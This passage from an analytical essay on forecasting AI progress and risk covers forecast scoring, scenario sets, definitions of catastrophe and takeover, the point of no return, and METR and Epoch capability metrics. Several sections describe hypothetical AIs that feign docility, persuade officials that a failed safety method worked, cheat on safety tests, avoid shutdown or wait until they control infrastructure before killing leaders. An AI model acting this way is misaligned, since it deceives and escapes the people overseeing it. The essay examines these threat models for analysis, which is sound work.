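| | Ordinary year | Strange year |
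|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 0.159 | 0.539 |
| Baseline (always 30%) | 0.210 | 0.330 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Forecaster's skill | 0.24 | −0.63 |

In the strange year, the forecaster did much worse than the baseline, and always answering 50% would have beaten both.

One year of poor forecasts does not show that the world has become unpredictable. Ten questions are too few to rule out bad luck, and the forecaster may be unskilled. The errors might also be easy to correct. Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated AI progress, and people who consistently err in the same direction can adjust. The test should therefore use the best forecasters available, give them time to learn from their mistakes, and update the baseline as well. If they still show no skill after several rounds, the events are probably unpredictable, at least with current methods.

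To find how far ahead people can predict, a forecaster can score predictions made three months, six months, one year and two years in advance. If predictions used to show skill up to two years ahead and now show it only up to six months ahead, the forecasting horizon has shortened.

A forecast can also have some skill but still be too vague to act on. In the four scenarios that Hobbs and colleagues give for mid-2030, AI's time horizon for software tasks, at 50% success, ranges from four hours to more than a month. That range is too wide to help a school decide whether to teach programming, but it might not matter to a power company that would build the same power station in every scenario.

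Some uncertainty in a forecast can come from poor measurements of the present. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4.4 times the central estimate with the old set of tasks and 2.3 times with the new one, which METR still considers very wide. The ratio fell because METR had added more long tasks, not because the model had become more predictable.

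Models that fit the past can fail on new data. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, reports that in March 2024 AI could complete tasks of about four minutes with 50% success. Doubling every seven months from there would have given about 40 minutes by February 2026, but the actual figure was 12 hours, 18 times as long.

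Progress that outpaces a trend does not by itself show that prediction failed, because a faster trend might fit. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, estimates that time horizons now grow tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. If forecasters have to keep replacing their trend, and each new one soon fails too, that is much stronger evidence that the period is unpredictable.

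They can also look for assumptions that are about to stop being true. The Second Thoughts essay lists several that very capable AI and robots would break. For example, most economic models assume that a country can add factories quickly but not workers. They also assume that each new worker needs years of training, whereas a company can copy a trained AI in seconds. A model that relies on these assumptions could fit every year of data so far and fail as soon as AI and robots supply most of the labour.

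A period could reasonably be called unpredictable if, for four quarters in a row, the best available forecasters do no better than an up-to-date baseline on a fixed type of question about the year ahead. The one-year horizon and the four quarters are arbitrary, and a forecaster can change them to suit the decision at hand, but people could check whether a period met the definition.

### A century of change in a decade

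*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a sped-up century that shows what such a period might contain. In it, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. Scientists discover nuclear fission about 200 days before the first atomic bomb test. Thirty former colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year.

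Faster change would be hard to handle because people would not speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, history would simply happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions with fixed timetables would also struggle to keep up. The US Food and Drug Administration has to give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, and at ten times the pace, five months' worth of change would happen in those 15 days.

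MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to cause a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the total amount of thinking AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the two are about equal, their combined total will start growing at close to AI's rate. The bottlenecks that could stall a software explosion are also reasons to doubt this forecast, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect progress to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly, but particle physics and drug development need slow or expensive experiments.

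Much of the change could be good. They mention longer healthy lives and enough wealth for everyone to live like today's billionaires. They also list ten "grand challenges" that could decide how well the future goes. Several could turn the period into a catastrophe:

- AI systems that take over
- new weapons, such as engineered diseases and swarms of drones
- a small group that uses AI to seize power
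- a set of values that becomes permanent before people have thought it through

The other challenges would not necessarily end in disaster. For example, people would have to decide who owns resources in space and what rights digital minds should have. But if such minds can suffer, treating billions of them badly could be a catastrophe that most people fail to notice. AI could also make it harder for people to tell what is true, which would make the period less predictable even if it did no other harm.

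The last century was catastrophic by the loose standard above, because the Second World War killed tens of millions of people, but not by a standard that counts only permanent damage to humanity's future. A forecaster who predicts "rapid change without catastrophe" therefore has to say whether the compressed century would count as a catastrophe.

Less time to think also makes catastrophe more likely, so unpredictability can lead to harm even though the two are separate questions. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that if the participants had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

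### How published scenarios divide the future

Several groups have published sets of scenarios for AI, and the criteria that separate their scenarios vary a lot. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, come closest to treating unpredictability and harm separately. They start by asking whether AI progress fizzles out. If it doesn't, they ask whether civilisation remains recognisable, and then whether the result is good or bad:

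| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation recognisable | Futurama | AI-Dystopia |
| Civilisation not recognisable | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |

In the Futurama scenario, AI causes a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, but it remains a tool and does much more good than harm. In AI-Dystopia, similar technology brings mass surveillance and enriches a tiny elite. In Singularia, superhuman AIs look after us like benevolent gods, and in Paperclipalypse they wipe us out.

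"Recognisable" does not mean quite the same thing as "predictable." The industrial revolution left civilisation recognisable, but few people in 1750 could have foreseen it. Paperclipalypse would leave civilisation unrecognisable, but someone who accepts the assumptions behind it can easily predict that outcome, if not how it happens.

The line between good and bad is blurry too. Aaronson and Barak admit that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia. This makes forecasts about the five worlds hard to score. In August 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) gave Futurama 30%, AI-Dystopia 26% and Singularia 18%, which left about a quarter for the other two. In 2050 somebody will have to decide between Futurama and AI-Dystopia, and reasonable judges could disagree. The forecasters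 also have little reason to estimate the chance of Paperclipalypse accurately, because nobody would be alive to score them if it happened.

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, separates its five scenarios mainly by whether AI that automates research makes progress fast or progress levels off, and by whether a single organisation dominates or many compete. Each scenario has two endings.

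These are based on nine yes-or-no questions with fairly precise thresholds. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times as fast, and a developer counts as a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the Centre for Future Generations discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest.

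It also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. Misuse was judged to matter more for policy, though these futures were not considered unlikely. The number of bad endings in a set like this is therefore not evidence of how likely a bad ending is.

Hobbs and colleagues use one criterion, the rate of AI progress up to 2030. Progress can stall, slow, continue or accelerate. The Government Office for Science considers six uncertainties, including AI's abilities, security, job losses and cooperation between countries. It groups its five scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off.

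| | What separates the scenarios | Is there a scenario for stagnation? | How the set treats harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson and Barak | Whether AI fizzles, whether civilisation stays recognisable, whether the result is good | Yes, AI-Fizzle | As a separate question |
| Centre for Future Generations | Speed of progress, number of leading developers | Yes, Plateau | Through two endings for each scenario |
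| Hobbs and colleagues | Rate of progress to 2030 | Yes, Progress Stalls | Not a criterion |
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties, grouped by rate of progress | Only a slowdown | Through several of the six uncertainties |

None of the four sets uses predictability as a criterion, so a forecaster who wants to know whether people will be able to predict what comes next has to add that question.

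A definition of stagnation should use a rate, such as less than one doubling of the time horizon in two years, rather than a fixed level. For software tasks, Hobbs and colleagues set the time horizon for the Progress Stalls scenario in mid-2030 at four hours, twice what AI could do when they made the estimate. AI had reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month their paper came out. That rules out the four-hour level, but progress could still stall at a higher one. They note that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop. In that case, AI in 2030 would have the abilities of one scenario and the growth rate of another.

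Stagnation isn't necessarily safe either. In one ending of the Plateau scenario, AI becomes a useful everyday tool. In the other, a late improvement makes AI agents more reliable, and people strip the safeguards from a freely available model. Criminals then use the model to attack companies and local governments around the world.

Hobbs and colleagues and the Government Office for Science do not give probabilities for their scenarios. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but they had little confidence in this and thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. The Government Office for Science argues that deep uncertainty differs from risk because collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve it. Using scenarios without probabilities is a sensible way to test whether a policy would work in very different futures.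 But anyone choosing between two policies that suit different futures needs some idea of which future is more likely. Rough probabilities can help, and scoring them later will show whether they were useful.

### Telling from the inside

The main difficulty with this regime is that people living through it may be unable to tell whether a catastrophe lies ahead. Aaronson and Barak point out that the AIs in Paperclipalypse might pretend to be docile tools until they were ready to act, so the world would look like Futurama until then.

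The Take-off scenario from the Centre for Future Generations has two endings that follow from the same events up to 2030. By then, AI systems run entire organisations, and people mostly approve whatever the AI recommends. In one ending, the world becomes healthier and richer, and by 2032 humanity slows down to decide what sort of future it wants. In the other, most safety researchers are confident that they have solved alignment, but in early 2032 drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within 24 hours. Most of the advanced AIs had been waiting to act until they controlled enough of the world's infrastructure.

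A few calm years may be only weak evidence that we are safe. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that we are heading for catastrophe, and that the AIs would hide it well if we were. If 95% of years pass without an alarming incident when we are safe, and 90% do when we are heading for catastrophe, then three calm years lower the chance of catastrophe only from 20% to about 18%.

Now suppose that small failures usually come before big ones, so that only half of the years before a catastrophe are calm. Three calm years then reduce the chance to less than 4%. A quiet period can reasonably reassure people who expect weaker AIs to fail visibly before stronger ones become dangerous, but not people who expect the AIs to hide their intentions. More quiet years will do little to settle their disagreement.

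Unpredictability might also make AI more cautious. In the comments on *Five Worlds of AI*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI could have thousands of desires, none of which requires people to live happily. Barak replies that even a very intelligent AI could not see far into the future, so it would have reason to conserve things it might need later, including people. But an AI could keep people alive for that reason without leaving them in control. In the bad ending of *Take-off*, the AIs spare a part of the Earth for humans, who live there in comfort and may never leave.

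Forecasters can judge whether the current period is unpredictable by scoring recent forecasts. They can call it "not catastrophic" only so far, so that label needs a date and a separate estimate of the chance of a later catastrophe.

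## Defining catastrophe, takeover and the point of no return

So far, "catastrophe" has loosely meant an event that kills millions of people. That is too vague for scoring forecasts, and it leaves out futures in which nobody dies but people lose all control over what happens. Sharper definitions are based on deaths, humanity's long-term prospects or who is in control, and the same event often meets one definition but not another.

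### Deaths and damage

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the study, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

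Ten per cent of today's population is about 800 million people. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify. The Black Death and Genghis Khan's armies each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over a few decades. Because of the five-year limit, a disaster that killed 1.5% of people every year for 20 years would not count as a catastrophe, even though it would kill about a quarter of humanity.

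The choice of threshold also changed the forecasts. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups therefore differed by a factor of about two on catastrophe and six on extinction.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, has a far lower threshold. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people," or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

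- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The tournament's death threshold is about 16 million times the law's. Each suits its purpose, because a law has to make companies act long before humanity is in danger, whereas the tournament was about whether humanity would survive the century. But someone who hears only that AI has "a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe" could take "catastrophe" in either sense.

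### Lost potential

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." Extinction would qualify, but so would a worldwide dictatorship that never ended, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered.

"Potential" is hard to define. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a global dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of ever overthrowing. If humanity's potential is the best future that remains possible, this dictatorship has destroyed none of it. Greaves therefore prefers to ask how much an event lowers the expected value of the future, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their likelihood. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a permanent dictatorship is worth 5. With a 1% chance of escape, the expected value under the dictatorship is about 6. The dictatorship leaves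 the value of the best possible future at 100 but lowers the expected value by about 94%.

This fixes the dictatorship case, but someone still has to decide what each future is worth. Greaves thinks that AI replacing humans as the dominant species need not be a catastrophe, from an impartial point of view, if the AIs are sentient too or create other beings with good lives. Many people would call that the worst catastrophe in history. They could agree with Greaves about everything that will happen and still give a very different probability of existential catastrophe.

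Forecasters have also struggled to turn Ord's definition into a question they can score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI spent eight weeks trying to find out why. Jhrosenberg, one of the researchers, explains in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the team wanted to stay close to Ord's definition but could not find a satisfying way to judge whether a dystopia was unrecoverable or humanity's potential had been lost. They settled on extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse," in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

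These numbers are clear, but it would take a million years to know whether the definition had been met. The definition also excludes a permanent dictatorship, whether AIs or people run it, as long as enough people are alive and the economy is productive.

### Lost control

According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, Christiano defined AI takeover in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth the way humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require deaths.

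Taken literally, this would include AIs that people had deliberately and happily put in charge. Replying to Jhrosenberg, Ryan Greenblatt suggests counting a takeover only in two cases. In the first, people did not intend those AIs to be their successors. In the second, they did, but the AIs had importantly different aims, meaning that the people who appointed them would later think it much better to have kept control or appointed better-aligned AIs.

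People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it, which is usually called gradual disempowerment. A company might let AI choose its suppliers, then its staff and then its strategy, because competitors that do so make more money. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies and relies mostly on robot soldiers has less reason to care what voters want. Each step could be legal, popular and easy to reverse by itself. The result could be much the same as after a takeover, but without a specific date on which people lost control.

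Three hypothetical events show how much these definitions differ. In the first, a pandemic kills 1% of the world's population within a year. In the second, people permanently lose control to AIs without bloodshed. In the third, the world suffers a severe depression and recovers after ten years.

| Definition | Threshold | Pandemic | Bloodless loss of control | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property, in certain AI incidents | Only if AI contributed in one of the listed ways | Only if an incident also cost over $1 billion in property | Probably not |
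| Tournament catastrophe | 10% of people die within five years | No | No | No |
| Tournament extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | No | No | No |
| Unrecoverable collapse | Tiny economy or population for a million years | No | No | No |
| Existential catastrophe (Ord) | Humanity's long-term potential destroyed | Almost certainly not | Probably, but it depends on what the AIs do | No |
| AI takeover (Christiano) | AIs call the shots and nobody can stop them | No | Yes | No |
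| Gradual disempowerment | People lose control through many small steps | No | Yes, if it happened that way | No |

The pandemic would kill about 80 million people, roughly as many as the Second World War, but most of these definitions exclude it. None of them clearly includes the depression, even though it could ruin hundreds of millions of lives. Forecasters who care about such events need lower thresholds, such as the death of 1% of people within five years or a 10% fall in world output.

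The second column of answers matters most for arguments about AI. The tournament's low figures for extinction are weak evidence about the chance of a takeover, because a takeover that left people alive would not count as extinction.

### The point of no return

Even a good definition of takeover may give the wrong date for planning. Kokotajlo cares most about the point of no return, the day when people can no longer do much to make AI less dangerous. That day may come while the world still looks normal.

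The point of no return could come when a dangerous AI finishes training or goes into use. It could also come years earlier, because of weaker systems. For example, AI that is very good at persuasion might make it much harder for people to agree on what is true, and therefore on what to do about more powerful AI.

In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the method that was supposed to make an AI safe has failed, and a small group of researchers is warning people about it. The AI might only have to persuade the people in power that the method worked and that the researchers are paranoid. Many respected people will probably be saying so already, so the AI would just have to support them. Once the people in power are persuaded, further delay helps the AI.

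Suppose the AI finishes training in March 2028 and the government accepts assurances about its safety in June. Nobody challenges the decision again, and AIs openly take charge in 2032. A law passed in 2029 to require stricter safety tests would come three years before the takeover, but a year too late to prevent it if the AI could already cheat on the tests.

One objection is that nobody can recognize the point of no return when it happens. Greaves considers a dictatorship that has become permanent before anyone has evidence that it has. Finding out later would be terrible news, but the catastrophe would already have happened. People could also mistake a temporary takeover for a permanent one, since they could not be certain just afterward that it was permanent. If they regained control in 2035, they would know that a takeover in 2029 had not been the point of no return. Still lacking control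 in 2035 would not prove that it had been, because they might regain control later.

The date also depends on what people would have done. Suppose the chance of keeping or regaining control of AI changes like this:

| At the start of | If governments respond about as well as they usually do | If governments do everything they can |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 60% | 95% |
| 2029 | 8% | 80% |
| 2030 | 2% | 40% |
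| 2031 | 1% | 4% |

If the point of no return comes when the chance of success falls below 10%, it comes during 2028 on the first assumption and during 2030 on the second. Greaves rejects a definition of existential catastrophe that assumes people will act as well as possible, because many catastrophes would happen because people didn't. But the second assumption seems more useful for defining the point of no return. Under the first, people would conclude at the start of 2029 that they should give up, when they would still have an 80% chance of success if they tried hard enough.

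A forecaster can make the point of no return less speculative by specifying how humans would try to regain control. For example, it could be the date after which a joint order from the American and Chinese governments to switch off every large data centre would have less than a 10% chance of restoring human control. People would still disagree about when the chance falls below 10%, but they would all be assessing the same order.

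A third objection is that people may lose control too gradually for the loss to have a date. Kokotajlo accepts that people will probably lose influence over an extended period. European colonialism, which he uses as a precedent, was also gradual, and no historian could name the year when Europe's dominance was settled. A forecaster can instead give two dates, one for when the chance of regaining control falls below 50% and another for when it falls below 10%.

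Since nobody can observe the point of no return directly, forecasters need proxies. One candidate is AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find such abilities by 2030. But a question could rank that high without resolving much of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute expected one of its best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

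Another question is whether a decision to stop would work. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano thinks security at the leading AI companies is so weak that an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead if they slowed down for safety. He says fixing this would take at least months, possibly six to 12. A company's ability to switch off its own AI therefore doesn't show that the world could stop.

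Both proxies can mislead. An AI might be able to avoid shutdown but never try to, or it might cooperate with every shutdown drill because it is waiting for a better opportunity.

### What a timeline runs until

People often say that their "timeline" is 2029 without saying what happens then. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six things it could be the time until:

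1. an AI system with particular capabilities exists
2. AI has some effect on the physical world
3. human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice (the point of no return)
4. AI has taken over AI research, and people are effectively out of the loop
5. AIs have visibly taken over and are clearly in charge
6. every person is dead

The events could happen in a different order, and some may never happen. Only the last would have an unmistakable date. Mowshowitz expects both recursive self-improvement and the loss of control to be gradual, but still finds it useful to speak of a point when each has happened.

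Imagine two forecasters who both say "2029":

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI does research better than any person | **2029** | 2027 |
| Point of no return | 2034 | **2029** |
| Visible takeover | 2037 | 2030 |

The first two forecasters are between two and seven years apart on every event, even though they seem to agree. A third forecaster whose "2027" referred to AI research might agree with the second about everything.

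The same forecaster can also give different milestones very different probabilities for the same year. Mowshowitz considers both of these milestones less likely than not in 2027, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher not far below 50% and calls passing the point of no return unlikely, though a realistic possibility.

### What Christiano said in 2026

Christiano's recent statements show how easily the event, period or assumptions behind a risk estimate can be left out. In September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control." He said the numbers were subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. In November he gave the Toronto lectures and then an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), in which he spoke as a private citizen and not for the board.

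| When | Event | Period | Assumption | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Irreversible loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| September | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November, lectures | AI takeover | Three years | AI development goes as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November, lectures | AI takeover | Three years | Realistic policy responses | "Exceptionally high" |
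| November, interview | AI takeover | One year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November, interview | AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that significantly slow it | "Significantly more than" 10% |
| November, interview | Superintelligence exists | One year | No slowdown | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" |

He was clearly more worried by November, but it is hard to tell by how much from his one-year estimates of 4% and, two months later, 10%. In terms of ratios, 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1%, and a takeover is not quite the same event as an irreversible loss of control.

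We also cannot divide 10% by one-third and conclude that superintelligence would have a 30% chance of taking over, because only the one-third is conditional on nobody slowing down.

Summaries tend to drop these details. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives a 50% chance that "things end disastrously" if development goes as fast as possible, without the three-year limit. The title of Patel's interview warns of AIs "that can overthrow the government" within 12 months, which describes an ability that an AI might have and not use.

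Christiano also told the Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason that most of them would die (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). The subtitle of *Driverless* turns this into the much stronger claim that AI "will probably kill most of us." If someone has a 30% chance of dying in an AI accident and every other cause is less likely, then AI is the most likely cause of death, but the person will probably die of something else.

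*OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes two other researchers who gave similar warnings in the same weeks, but about different events. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months, but gave no probability. Losing that control is close to a point of no return. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave "maybe 20%" to misaligned AI making normal life impossible within a year, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. His 20% doesn't necessarily conflict with Christiano's 10%, because a war can happen without a takeover.

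### Keeping the cause out of the definition

Shlegeris's event must be caused by misalignment. If a government started a major war using AI that did exactly as it was told, the forecast would not come true, even though life would be just as disrupted. SB 53 also includes a cause in its definition, which would exclude a pandemic that killed 80 million people if no AI model had contributed.

This can be sensible. Greaves notes that adding a cause makes a definition more informative, but also narrower and less simple. A law about AI companies should cover harm from AI. In a forecast, however, it hides what people disagree about. It is better to define the harm by its results and ask about the cause separately:

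1. What is the chance that at least 10% of people die within some five-year period before 2050?
2. If that happens, what is the chance that it would not have happened without AI?
3. If AI was necessary, was it acting against its developer's wishes, or was a person using it as a weapon?

Two forecasters might both put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 6%. If one thinks there is a 50% chance that AI would be the cause of such a catastrophe and the other thinks 10%, their estimates of catastrophe from AI are 3% and 0.6%. Asking the two questions separately shows that they agree on the overall risk and disagree only about AI's share of it.

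*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI alignment is not the only thing that matters, since a few people who controlled superintelligence could also seize power. For everyone else, the result might be no better than an AI takeover. A forecaster can therefore define the outcome as most people permanently losing any say in how they are governed, and then estimate how likely it is that AIs, a small group of people or nobody in particular would be in charge.

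### Definitions a sceptic would accept

People who doubt that AI will take over often accept that it will become extremely capable. In the 2023 project, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100, and the median among those concerned about AI was 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

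The gap between the two groups depended heavily on the definition. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of extinction or unrecoverable collapse because of AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. For a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, major falls in population and very low self-reported well-being, the figures were 40% and 30%. The second question changed both the outcome and the period, so we cannot tell which change narrowed the gap more. However, the sceptics spread the risk over the whole thousand years, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100.

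A sceptic might also accept that AIs will run nearly everything but deny that this is a catastrophe. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), one of the main disagreements between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil was how well AIs that far exceeded people in numbers and thinking power would treat them. If the AIs treated people well, a sceptic could call the arrangement delegation rather than takeover, as when shareholders let managers run a company that the shareholders don't understand.

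But shareholders can dismiss the managers. Both sides could therefore agree to define control by whether people can take back decisions they have handed to AIs. Suppose an elected government, with clear public support, orders AIs to stop running the power grid. People still had control of the grid if they are running it a year later, and had lost it if the order has no effect, however comfortable they were. Sceptics would expect such orders to work and people who fear a takeover would not, so every real attempt would be evidence. The test can't settle the disagreement if people become so dependent on AI that no government ever gives the order.

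## Choosing indicators of a transition

A leading indicator moves before a transition, and a lagging indicator moves after it. In the flu outbreak, thermometer sales might be a leading indicator of a full ward, rising a few days before hospital admissions do, and deaths a lagging one, rising a week or two after. Leading indicators give more warning but also more false alarms. For example, people also buy thermometers for reasons unrelated to an outbreak.

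In AI, test results are usually leading indicators and economic statistics are lagging ones. Figures from inside AI companies fall in between, and would be the best evidence of faster research if companies published more of them.

### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a time horizon:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
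2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the AI's chance of success at each length of task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

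A 12-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer, since METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The choice of success rate can change how fast AI seems to be improving. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data:

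| | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Increase | 2.4-fold | 1.4-fold |

Both columns come from the same curves. The newer model improved most on long tasks, which it still often failed. METR finds that the two measures have followed very similar trends over the years, so the difference here may be noise. Still, a milestone based on time horizons has to specify the success rate.

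The choice of tasks matters too. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. The doubling time measured from 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Measured from 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth from tenfold a year to 17-fold.

The growth rate is still more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. If every task took people twice as long as METR thought, every time horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the errors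 differed between short and long tasks. For example, METR might have given the hardest tasks to its best people, who finished them unusually quickly. ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

The biggest problem now is that the best models pass almost all the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. If an AI passes almost every task, the data can't show whether its time horizon is 20 hours or 200. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

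*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update METR released in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

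Time horizons overstate how much ordinary work AI can do. METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and knowledge of earlier work. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire, who would be slower than someone familiar with the project. METR's notes also cite a study which found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed an automatic test.

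The time horizon can give years of warning before AI affects the economy. It gives less warning of a speedup in AI research, because METR's regular series covers only publicly available models and companies may already have better ones.

### Scores that combine many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around the limits of any single test by putting many tests on one scale. It treats each AI model as having an ability, *C*, and each test as having a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*. The expected score is

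$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A computer finds the values that best fit all the published scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can appear on the same scale if other models link their tests. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with 150 points would score 50% on it, one with 160 points 73%, and one with 170 points 88%. The first ten points add 23 percentage points, and the next ten add 15. When a test becomes too easy to separate the best models, Epoch AI can rely on harder ones.

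Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which lets it include unreleased models. METR estimates that the AECI has risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before. But METR cautions that AECI results may not reflect progress on less well-defined work, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Anthropic might also have trained its models to do well on these particular tests.

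Using any of these scores to detect acceleration has a more basic problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has an interval scale, one on which each extra unit represents the same improvement, as each degree represents the same change in temperature. Suppose a model's test score rises from 80% to 90% one year and to 95% the next. Progress halved if we count percentage points, but it was steady if we count error rate, which fell by half both times. The index involves a similar choice of scale, so going from 150 to 160 may not be as big an improvement as going from 130 to 140.

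The index can still be useful. A forecaster can check whether an apparent acceleration still appears on a different scale, or can relate each point to something with a natural unit, such as how much more research gets done.

### Predicting text

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which was the idea of the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

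To calculate it, someone shows the model a passage and records the probability it gave to each word just before that word appeared:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

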